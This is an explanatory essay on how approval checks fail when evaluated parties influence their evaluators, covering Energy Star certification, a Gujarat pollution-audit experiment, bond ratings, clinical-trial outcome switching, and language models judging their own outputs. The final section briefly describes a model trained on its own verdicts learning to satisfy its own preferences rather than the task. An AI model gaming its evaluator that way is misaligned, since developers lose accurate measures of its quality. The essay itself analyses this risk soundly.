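The two findings are compatible, because the inspector general measured the share of approved products that were bad, while GAO measured the share of bad products that were approved. In the inspector general's sample, 1.7% of approved products were bad. If the programme approved every good product and 75% of bad ones, that rate implies that about 2.2% of submissions were bad. On these figures, the gate lowered the share of bad products by half a percentage point, and the final rate was low almost entirely because manufacturers submitted few bad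 products.

Some of it is also due to an easy standard. EPA typically set its requirements so that the most efficient quarter of products would meet them. But when the inspector general had 30 unlabelled units tested, 60% of the DVD and audio products, 80% of the monitors and 40% of the printers met the requirements. The sample is small, with only five models of each type, but it suggests that manufacturers in these categories often had no need to cheat.

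The objection is therefore right that 75% is not the failure rate of labelled products, but honest mistakes could get through as well as fraud. A manufacturer that had made a mistake would have sent in the same kind of form as GAO did, with plausible but false figures, and the programme had no better way of catching it. In January 2010 Haier settled with the Department of Energy over four freezer models that may have used more power than reported because of a faulty part. Competitors sometimes tested each other's products and complained, which gave the programme some protection, but only after the products were on sale.

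A gate that depends on honest applicants is also vulnerable if less honest ones start to apply. About $300 million in new federal money for appliance rebates was making the Energy Star label more valuable just as GAO showed how easy it was to get. Two of the invented firms also received inquiries from real companies that wanted to buy their products.

### Independent testing from 2011

In September 2009, before GAO published its results, the two agencies agreed to require laboratory tests. The new rules took effect on 1 January 2011, according to GAO's *Energy Star* (2011). Before a product can carry the label, a laboratory that EPA recognises must now test it, and a recognised certification body must then approve it. There are more than 20 of these bodies and more than 500 laboratories, according to Energy Star.

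Manufacturers are still not fully separated from the evaluation of their products. EPA confirmed in a filing in late 2025 that they may still test products in their own laboratories, although an outside body has to certify the data. They also pay for the later checks on products already on sale. An experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat examined the effect of having the evaluated party pay.

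Those later checks have grown a lot. Between 2002 and the end of 2006, EPA tested only 160 models, when about 44,000 qualified for the label. In many categories, certification bodies must now test at least 10% of models each year. EPA may choose up to half of the models to be tested, and the certification body must pick the rest at random, according to Energy Star (2023).

EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) reports that the certification bodies tested 1,218 models in 2023 and found that 94% complied. EPA disqualified 74 models that year, some of which may have failed tests in earlier years. Lighting accounted for 45 of the disqualifications but only 132 of the tests.

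The drop from the inspector general's 98% to 94% doesn't show that products have become worse, because the newer tests cover many more categories and some target products under suspicion. Counts of disqualifications are just as hard to interpret. For products other than lighting, they rose from 51 in 2014 to 169 in 2015, but the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *ENERGY STAR Disqualifications on the Rise* suggests that EPA may have changed its approach to enforcement.

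These figures, too, cover only products that had already passed. The best evidence that the reform improved the approval gate is still GAO's original test, in which outside verification produced the only two rejections. A fictitious alarm clock would now have to pass laboratory testing. But a harder test is needed to show how the certification bodies treat real products that fall just short. Investigators could alter ordinary refrigerators to use slightly more power than the limit and submit them through a firm with no visible link to the government.

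EPA could also use records it already has, because certification bodies must report the products they reviewed and found ineligible. Manufacturers can choose their certification body, so a body that rejects far fewer refrigerators than its competitors would deserve a closer look.

Stricter checks have drawbacks. Some manufacturers told GAO in 2011 that they were considering reducing their participation in the programme because of the cost of testing. Others complained that going to court was the only way to get an independent review of an EPA decision to disqualify a product.

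Reports that EPA planned to eliminate the programme emerged in early 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026). Congress still set aside at least $33 million for it in fiscal year 2026. In March 2026, EPA and the Department of Energy agreed that the department would become the lead agency, and EPA's *ENERGY STAR* (2026) says the transfer will be complete by July 2027.

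EPA has not worked on updating the Energy Star criteria since early 2025, although it would normally review a requirement once labelled products made up about half of a market. As ordinary appliances improve, more of them will meet the old limits, and buyers will learn less from the label even if every test is accurate. The compliance rate may well rise, because EPA retired most of its lighting requirements at the end of 2024, and lighting products failed most often.

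## Changing who pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

Manufacturers pay for the checks on their Energy Star products and can choose who certifies them. Company auditors and credit rating agencies usually work on similar terms. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on how this arrangement affects an evaluator's verdicts. For about half of a group of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, the researchers changed who chose the pollution auditor, who paid, and whether anyone checked the auditor's figures.

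### How factories bought their audits

Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. The scheme required highly polluting factories to hire an audit firm every year. The auditor visited in three different seasons, measured pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A report of excess pollution could lead to a fine or closure.

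The scheme's rules included safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But the factory still chose the auditor and negotiated the fee, and the regulator did little to check the auditor's work.

Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. At these prices, auditors were probably skipping some measurements and making up the results.

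The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers then went to court to have the scheme abolished, complaining that the regulator never did anything with the reports. According to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School, they lost in 2010, and the court told the regulator to use the data.

### What the experiment changed

The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were subject to this kind of audit. Most made textiles. A random draw put 233 in the treatment group and left 240 under the old rules as a control group.

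Each treated factory had to use an auditor the researchers had picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees regardless of the audit's findings, enough to cover an honest audit and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of being checked, but not which ones the colleges would check.

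These three changes began in 2009. In 2010 the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, measured by how far an auditor's readings differed from the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee was still 45,000. The accuracy score averaged the differences across pollutants, so a reading that was too high could cancel out one that was too low.

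Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in 2010 worked in both groups at once, which let the researchers compare how the same firm reported under the two sets of rules.

### Checking the reports against a second measurement

Reported violations could rise because auditors became more honest or because factories polluted more, so the researchers needed a second measurement that didn't come from the auditor.

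Near the end of the second year, the colleges re-measured pollution at factories in both groups, sampling the same pollutants at the same points and with the same methods as the auditors. Auditors didn't know that anyone might check the control factories, and the researchers kept the results for those factories from the regulator.

The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the control group, which kept the old system, auditors reported 73% of factories just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) and only 7% above it. The colleges found 19% just under the limit and 59% above it.

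Readings can bunch just below a limit for innocent reasons. Factories may spend only as much as they need to comply, or the government may have set the limit where most can just meet it. In either case, the colleges' readings would have bunched there too. Factories also knew the audit dates in advance, so they could have run their filters harder on those dates. That might explain some of the gap, but it should also have led the auditors to report more very low readings than the colleges did, and they reported fewer. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure and document a very low one.

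The table covers all the pollutants in both groups. Its last two rows follow from the published figures, assuming auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the colleges | 44% | 39% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 16% | 33% |
| False-pass rate (violations that auditors reported as compliant) | 65% | 14% |
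| Risk of a violation after a report of compliance | 34% | 8% |

Under the old system, the risk of a violation was 44% overall and still 34% when the auditor reported compliance. Under the new one, it was 39% overall and 8% when the auditor reported compliance. False reports of compliance fell from 29% to 5% of all readings, a drop of about 80%.

The false-pass rates are minimums, because any clean readings that auditors reported as violations would offset some of the false passes in the calculation. Pollution also varies from day to day, so two honest measurements will sometimes fall on opposite sides of the limit, which probably matters more for the 14% than for the 65%. The researchers chose the control factories for re-measurement mainly to cover audit firms that worked in both groups, and other firms may have been more or less honest.

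When working under both sets of rules, the same audit firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at a treated factory than at a control factory. A stricter comparison that also accounts for the colleges' measurements points the same way but is too imprecise to be conclusive. Together with the low fees, these results suggest that most of the false passes came from the auditors' interest in pleasing their clients rather than a lack of skill, and that better training would have done little to prevent them.

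### How the factories responded

About six months after the last audit, the researchers surveyed pollution at factories in both groups, including those that had never submitted an audit report. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' own network, J-PAL, reports a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

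A few control factories with extremely high readings account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because those factories had a history of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the cuts seem to have come from the dirtiest fifth of readings, and many of these factories were so far over the limit that they could cut a lot and still break the law. Biochemical oxygen demand is a measure of how much oxygen the waste will take from a river. It averaged 191 milligrams per litre among factories whose waste water received no further treatment, while the limit was 30.

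The dirtiest factories also had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10% of the regulator's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the power, so a factory slightly over the limit had little reason to care whether its auditor told the truth. When inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, more than 70% of the responses were this severe.

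Treated factories also had unannounced visits from the colleges, and some may have cleaned up because of these visits rather than the audit reports. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

About 30% of factories in both the treatment and control groups submitted no audit report in a given year. The law allowed the regulator to close a factory for this, but in practice it usually kept running. The survey gives some sign that especially dirty factories in the control group were avoiding audits altogether, a problem that honest auditors can't fix.

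### Which part of the reform mattered

The researchers introduced the first three changes together because they had too few factories to test each one separately. They also expected the changes to depend on each other. Without the risk of a check on the readings, a factory could secretly pay an auditor it didn't choose. And if factories still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would get more work, whatever the checks found.

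The timing provides some evidence about the changes' separate effects. In the first season, before the researchers introduced accuracy pay, auditors reported about 0.22 standard deviations more pollution at treated factories than at control factories, so the first three changes had an effect of their own. Reported levels at treated factories then fell gradually, probably because the factories were getting cleaner. When accuracy pay began in 2010, reported levels at treated factories rose by 0.26 standard deviations, while those at control factories barely changed.

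Accuracy pay is the most likely cause of the jump, but other things changed at the same time. The researchers reassigned auditors that year, and more firms took part. Each auditor had also seen how the accuracy formula scored its first-year readings, and this feedback could have improved the reports even without the money.

Duflo and colleagues found tentative evidence that the checks also mattered. During the final round of re-measurement, auditors in the control group reported more accurately if the colleges had recently checked one of their other clients. Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the treatment's effect, because firms that worked in both groups had the extra income but reported more honestly only for the treated factories.

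Italy has tried random assignment without the rest of the Gujarat package. Towns there must have an outside auditor approve their accounts, and until 2011 the mayor chose the auditor. A reform then introduced a random draw, which took effect in each town when its current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) used these staggered dates to compare towns that had switched with towns that had not yet switched. Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards, both figures were 1% or less.

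Towns with a randomly assigned auditor increased their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly by collecting more of the property tax owed. The effect was larger where the previous auditor had been in a first term and could still be reappointed. This suggests that taking away the evaluated party's choice of evaluator can be enough to change its behaviour. But Italian auditors also advise towns throughout the year, and Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not whether the auditors' reports were true.

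### Bond ratings after issuers began to pay

A change in who pays for credit ratings provides a similar test. In 1974 Standard & Poor's switched from charging investors for its bond ratings to charging the companies that issued the bonds, as Moody's had done four years earlier. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's before the switch, but the difference disappeared afterwards.

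The comparison with Moody's rules out the explanation that bonds in general had become safer, because Moody's ratings would then have risen too. The increase averaged about a fifth of a rating category and occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

Higher ratings can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors, and concluded that their higher ratings were better informed. Jiang and colleagues could compare Standard & Poor's only with another agency, whereas the Gujarat researchers could send someone to measure the pollution again. Jiang and colleagues' study is therefore good evidence that payment changes ratings, but weaker evidence that it makes them less accurate.

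Charging the readers of a verdict can also bias it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that investor-paid ratings lean towards what suits the positions those investors hold. Gujarat's central fund avoided both problems because neither the factories nor anyone who would gain from a bad report paid the auditor.

### A reputation for honesty or for leniency

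Defenders of paid evaluators argue that reputation keeps them honest. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, which compares ratings paid for by issuers and by investors, summarises their argument that no fee is worth losing investors' confidence, because a rating agency depends on it so much. The argument holds only if customers prefer an evaluator that readers trust. In Gujarat, the customers were factories, and most wanted a report that kept them out of trouble, so a reputation for leniency brought in business. An honest report had little value to most of them because the regulator hardly used the reports.

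Reputation had some effect. In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), the same researchers compared 17 audit firms that control factories had hired. Fifteen reported less pollution than the colleges found, seven of them by more than chance could explain. But a few were accurate, and the head of the regulator said his staff knew which auditors were good.

The accurate firms seem to have earned more, although with only 17 firms the difference in fees could be due to chance. A factory whose auditor ranked at the 75th percentile for accuracy was also about 22% less likely to receive a costly penalty in a given year than one whose auditor ranked at the 25th. The researchers think that cleaner factories hired accurate auditors to show the regulator they had nothing to hide.

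This helps clean factories, but an honest auditor's reputation doesn't stop a dirty factory from hiring a lenient one. Reputation might work better if the regulator rejected reports from lenient firms, but the scheme accepted reports from any certified auditor.

Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better in markets with only a few large evaluators, since each has more to lose. They add that the recent history of American auditors and rating agencies shows that reputation can't always be relied on without oversight.

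### What the reform needed

The reform depended on a regulator that could make a factory accept an auditor it had not chosen. The court had already made audits compulsory, so factories could not legally avoid random assignment by going without one. The reform also needed qualified auditors, and more volunteered each year than the experiment could use, partly because it paid well.

It also depended on a quantity that someone else could remeasure. Two teams can sample the same chimney ten days apart and expect roughly similar results, and neither has to rely on the other's judgement. Many verdicts are harder to check. A bond rating is a forecast, so testing it requires waiting to see how many similar bonds default. A second team can rerun a test on an AI model if it has access to the same version, but no instrument can measure whether the model's remaining risks are acceptable.

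The people who re-measure must be independent too. The colleges were suitable because they never audited this class of factory themselves. Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might begin to collude with the auditors if the system ran longer than the experiment's two years.

The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and tentatively value the reduction in pollution at $7,300, though they stress that both figures rest on strong assumptions. They also tested more frequent government inspections. According to their grant report, reproduced by Grantome, this was an expensive way to reduce pollution, because inspectors had to visit and threaten many factories to get a few to clean up.

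Gujarat adopted most of the reform in January 2015. 3ie, a non-profit organisation that helped to fund the experiment, says the scheme included random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. According to J-PAL, factories now pay the fixed fee, and software has assigned the auditors since March 2015, so neither the factories nor the regulator's staff can choose them. 3ie attributes the change partly to political agreement among regulators, factories and auditors that the old system didn't work. Such agreement is unusual, since the auditor and the audited party often both benefit from the existing arrangement. In Italy, for example, large towns won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee in 2019.

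India's national government has since adopted part of the Gujarat model. Its Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) require random assignment of auditors, although two other provisions mention audits that the company itself assigns. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They let the government ban auditors who falsify data, but don't require anyone to re-measure a random share of the readings. In June 2026 the environment minister presented the audits as a way to curb illegal mining (*Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining*, 2026).

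The lack of routine re-measurement is a serious gap because a randomly assigned auditor can still take a bribe or skip the visit and report a figure just under the limit, and the government would have no regular way to find out.

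## Fixing the criteria before the results: clinical trials

Gujarat's limit on airborne particles was fixed before auditors took their readings, so an auditor who wanted to pass a factory that exceeded it had to write down a false figure. But researchers testing a drug can reach a false conclusion from accurate figures if they can choose which figure counts after seeing the results.

Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures several outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks, hospital stays and blood pressure. By convention, researchers call a difference between the groups statistically significant if a useless drug would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Each outcome then has a 95% chance of correctly showing nothing. With k independent outcomes, the chance that at least one shows a false success is

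1 − 0.95ᵏ.

This comes to about 23% for five outcomes, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Many trials use a two-sided test, which splits the 5% equally between false benefits and false harms. The chance of at least one false benefit is then 12% for five outcomes and 22% for ten. Outcomes measured in the same patients tend to be correlated, which usually lowers these figures.

This can happen without dishonesty. A cardiologist who finds fewer hospital stays but no fewer deaths may sincerely decide that hospital stays were the better measure. If the results had been reversed, they might have found equally good reasons to use deaths as the measure instead.

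Choosing the outcome after seeing the results makes a pass less informative, as in the earlier example of a judge with three tests. If a trial with one fixed outcome passes 80% of useful drugs and 5% of useless ones, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 16. Picking the best of ten independent outcomes lowers the ratio to at most 2.5.

Researchers can test ten outcomes fairly by requiring stronger evidence for each, for example a significance level of 0.5% instead of 5%, but they then miss more real effects. Readers also need to know that there were ten outcomes, which they can't learn from a paper that mentions only the successful one.

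### Naming one outcome in public

The usual remedy is for researchers to name one primary outcome before the trial enrols its first patient, and to judge the trial's success by that outcome. They still report the others, called secondary outcomes, but a good result on one of them is mainly a reason to run another trial. They also have to define the primary outcome precisely, because "less pain" leaves them free to choose the scale and the week later, and four measures taken at three visits give them 12 outcomes to choose from.

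A public registry records the choice of criteria with a date, so outsiders can check it. A 1997 US law created the largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. According to *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016), registration became common after 2005, when a committee of medical journal editors made it a condition of publication. Trials that began recruiting in or after July 2005 had to register before enrolling anyone.

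The registry is public, so outsiders can also count the trials whose results never appear. A company that runs ten trials of a useless drug and publishes only the best one can make the drug look effective by chance, just as a researcher can by picking the best of ten outcomes. Naming a primary outcome in each trial doesn't prevent this.

### Large heart trials before and after 2000

The best-known evidence that registration matters comes from Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015). They collected 55 trials of drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded all of them, and each cost more than $500,000 a year.

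Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. One trial in each period found significant harm, and the rest found no significant difference. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, while all of the later ones had.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If the investigators had been free to make that outcome the main one, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, depending on how many of the two successful trials are among the twelve. That range is close to the earlier rate.

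Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations for the drop in the success rate. Placebo comparisons made up 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones, which suggests that new treatments did not face tougher competition. Less company involvement is an unlikely cause, since companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials. Hidden failures don't explain the drop either, because hiding them would have raised the success rate, and nearly all trials of this size are published anyway. More precise methods should have made real benefits easier to detect. They also thought a shortage of promising new drugs was unlikely, because regulators had already approved all the treatments.

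Two explanations remained. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, so a new treatment could add less benefit. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

### Did registration cause the fall?

Kaplan and Irvin say that their study can't show this. No trial in the first period was registered in advance and every trial in the second was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible.

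The earlier trials on their list more often measured a proxy for health, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug may improve without preventing any heart attacks. Even without those trials, the share that found a benefit fell at least as steeply. Among trials whose primary outcome was death or a clinical event such as a stroke, seven of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and one of 21 afterwards.

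The dates fit the registration explanation less well. The study counted a trial as registered if it was registered before publication, which may be years after it began. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the 1997 law, and none of the twelve found a benefit. Registration can't have influenced their original design, although it may have limited what their investigators could report at the end.

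Switching outcomes also cannot explain the earlier success rate on its own. If every treatment had been useless, investigators using a two-sided test would have needed about 33 independent outcomes per trial to reach a 57% success rate, so some of the earlier treatments must have worked. One of those trials found that beta-blockers reduced deaths after a heart attack, and such drugs became part of the ordinary care that later treatments had to improve on.

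Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same period avoids most of these problems. *Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) did so for 1,122 trials published in December 2012 in all fields of medicine. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* covers 425 trials with a clear result. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* covers only acupuncture, and *Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016* covers only anaesthesia.

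| Trials compared | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| All fields, December 2012 | 52% | 61% |
| 425 trials with a clear result | 64% | 89% |
| Acupuncture | 53% | 56% |
| Anaesthesia (registered in advance or not) | 67% | 73% |

The differences all point the same way, but the two in single fields could easily be due to chance, and the 89% is based on only 35 unregistered trials. After adjusting for size, funding and methods, Odutayo and colleagues found registered trials 13% less likely to report a positive result, and described this as little evidence of a difference. A reduction of that size would have lowered the heart trials' success rate from 57% to about 49%, so about 12 of the 25 later trials would have succeeded, rather than the two that did.

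Researchers who register their trials may also be more careful in other ways, which could bias these comparisons. Dechartres and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing trials that addressed the same medical question. Trials not registered in advance showed effects about 19% larger, measured by the odds ratio, though the confidence interval just included no difference.

Registration therefore probably lowered the heart trials' success rate, but most of the fall seems to have had other causes. Two successes in 25 is unusually few, even for very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* counted 33 successes in 120 of them.

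The comparisons may also understate the effect of fixing the criteria in advance, because registered trials did not always do so. Of the 593 registered trials in the December 2012 sample, 373 had registered after they started, and even a trial that registers on time can report something other than what it registered.

### Outcomes that changed after registration

In late 2015, a team at Oxford checked how often this happened (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). They compared every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks with its original protocol or, if none was available, its registry entry. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline that requires authors to report every pre-specified outcome and to declare and explain any changes. Whenever a paper broke this rule, the team sent the journal a letter for publication.

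| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *The BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |

Of the 67 trials, 58 needed a letter, and 23 letters appeared. Those in *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to appear. The papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without saying they were new.

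Not all of the 58 trials were seriously misleading. Many of the breaches concerned secondary outcomes, but 13 trials left out a primary outcome altogether. The team didn't judge whether the changes favoured the treatment. It cites an earlier review in which eight studies had examined this question and found that switching outcomes favoured significant results in about half the trials.

The editors' replies help explain why the rule had so little effect. The *New England Journal* said readers could compare the documents themselves, which took the team one to seven hours per trial. It also said it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT. Both the *New England Journal* and *JAMA* said they lacked the space to print every outcome, although the papers they published included new ones. *JAMA* considered inaccurate registry entries more the responsibility of the people who run the registries.

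The *New England Journal* also sent reporters a list of six supposed errors in the team's assessment of one trial. Goldacre and colleagues reply that the journal was wrong on all six. In one case its editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. Only one of the 58 papers received a formal correction to its outcomes, from *The BMJ*.

Most of these journals chose not to enforce their written criterion for accepting papers, even though they had evidence that authors were breaking it. Authors can't be relied on to enforce it either. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* covers submissions to that journal from 2021 to 2023. Authors answered a question about timing for 72 late-registered trials, and for 60 of these they claimed to have registered in advance.

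More recent work has found that trials still often change their outcomes. According to *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials*, 26 of 54 trials made a high-impact change to a primary outcome, although the most common kind of change was a clearer definition. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* examined 122 drug trials. Between the first and last registry entries, 71% changed the primary outcome, compared with 7% between the last entry and publication. An editor who compared the paper with only the latest entry would have missed most of the changes.

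### Trials paid for by the manufacturer

Companies follow the registration rule better than academics do. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* found that 7.8% of industry trials had not been properly registered, compared with a quarter of other trials. However, industry trials are more likely than others to favour the company's product.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review of medical evidence by Andreas Lundh and four other researchers, combined 75 papers on this pattern. Studies with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable efficacy results (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions also agreed less often with their own results.

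Standard checks for bias did not explain the difference. Industry studies did as well as others on most of them and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors unaware of who receives which treatment. But the checks apply to one study at a time, so they can't detect whether a company funds trials only of its most promising drugs or compares them with weak competitors.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) removed both possibilities by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives. The antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by its manufacturer, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a product appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

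Differences in dose, trial length and patients explained almost none of the effect, although Oostrom could measure only some features of each trial's design. The main cause seems to have been that companies did not publish unfavourable trials. Under assumptions that Oostrom calls strong, this accounts for roughly 50% to 90% of the effect, depending on how many trials are missing.

The sponsorship effect was smaller after the journals' 2005 rule, and smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones. This fits the idea that registration makes failures harder to hide. But a 2007 US law also required many trials to report their results, and attitudes to openness were changing, so the comparison has some of the same problems as the one for heart trials.

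Newer research suggests that a funder's control over a trial matters more than its money. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined studies covering 2,725 trials and found no clear overall link between commercial funding and the size of the effect. In the studies that assessed whether the funder could influence the trial, trials at high risk of such influence exaggerated effects by 12% on average. The researchers planned this comparison in advance but call for confirmation. However, a preliminary result from a larger database, presented at the Peer Review Congress, shows that commercially funded trials exaggerated effects by about 10%.

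The current reporting guideline, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, asks authors to state the funder's exact role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting of a trial. This is more useful than the funder's name alone, because a company that only donates pills has far fewer chances to influence the result than one that employs the analysts.

### When the criterion turns out to be wrong

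The editors of the *Annals* objected to the Oxford team's project, arguing that a pre-specified outcome can prove to be a poor one. Pre-specification, they wrote, "is not an altar at which to worship". They have a point, because researchers choose the outcome when they know least about the treatment, and if they stick to a bad choice they may reject a drug that works.

The Coronary Drug Project, an early heart trial, shows the difficulty. It found no significant reduction in deaths during its planned follow-up. A later, unplanned follow-up found significantly fewer deaths among patients who had taken niacin, a form of vitamin B3. That could have been a real benefit that took years to appear, or a chance result from an extra look at the data. A new trial with its outcome fixed in advance is the natural way to find out. One such trial, AIM-HIGH, reported in 2011 that adding niacin brought no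 significant benefit. Its patients were already taking statins, however, so the trial did not settle whether niacin had helped the earlier patients.

Waiting for another trial isn't always practical, and CONSORT doesn't require it. Researchers may change an outcome during a trial if they declare the change and explain it. The Oxford team counted such changes as correct reporting, so the *Annals* editors were objecting to a rule that nobody had proposed. But authors declared only 14% of the outcomes they added.

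An amendment preserves the value of a fixed criterion only if the researchers make it before they know which version the treatment would pass. Blinding makes this possible even when a trial is well under way. Suppose the researchers planned to compare deaths and expected 400, but halfway through they see that there will be only about 200. They can add heart attacks to the primary outcome without knowing how many deaths occurred in each group. They are then basing the change on the total number of deaths, which provides very little evidence about whether the drug works.

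The amendment should be public and dated, explain the reason, and leave the original wording visible. It should also state who had seen which results by then, because a date alone doesn't show that. If researchers also report the result under the old criterion, readers can see whether the change altered the verdict. The rules for amendments would also suit other approval gates, such as when an AI developer revises its own safety thresholds, like Anthropic's for automated AI research.

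Goldacre and colleagues had to amend their own plan. At the end of the study, after collecting the data, they added two outcomes so that they could compare their figures with earlier research. One was the number of trials with any discrepancy in a primary outcome. Neither outcome was pre-specified, but the paper identifies both as additions, so readers can give them less weight.

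## Language models that judge their own work

The Oxford team took hours to check a single clinical trial against its registered outcomes. Companies that build AI models have far more to check, and they give much of this work to language models, programs that write text in response to a prompt. This is much cheaper than paying people to do it. For *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human scorers would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

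The judge is sometimes the same model that wrote the answers, or a closely related one. A model has no fee or job to protect, so of the three sources of bias described earlier, shared errors are the main worry. The developer still controls the judge, though, because it chooses the model and writes the judge's instructions.

### How the judges work

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one. In direct scoring, it rates a single answer, for example from 0 to 10. With a rubric, it decides whether the answer meets each criterion on a list. A criterion can be as simple as "no commas". HealthBench, a test for medical chatbots, has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations.

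Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, say that rubric verdicts are mainly used to rank models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and to train them. In training, the verdict works as a gate. A model earns a reward for answers that the judge approves and becomes more likely to produce similar ones, so a false pass makes it more likely to repeat the mistake. If the model is its own judge, it may get better at satisfying its own preferences without getting better at the task.

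A developer can also have a judge check an AI agent's work before accepting it. The studies discussed here tested judges on benchmarks rather than on decisions to release a model, where the stakes are higher and bad outputs may be harder to spot.

### Why picking its own answer doesn't make a judge biased

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from others. Counting how often a judge picks its own answers can't measure this, because a strong model's answers often are better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, start from a definition that allows for quality:

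bias = (how often the judge picks its own answer) − (how often its own answer is better).

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why the subtraction is necessary. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B, it picked its own 52.3% of the time. With Llama as the judge, Qwen's answers won only 50.0% of the time. A panel of three other models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by that standard Qwen slightly underrated its own work, even though the gap between its judgments and Llama's looks like self-preference.

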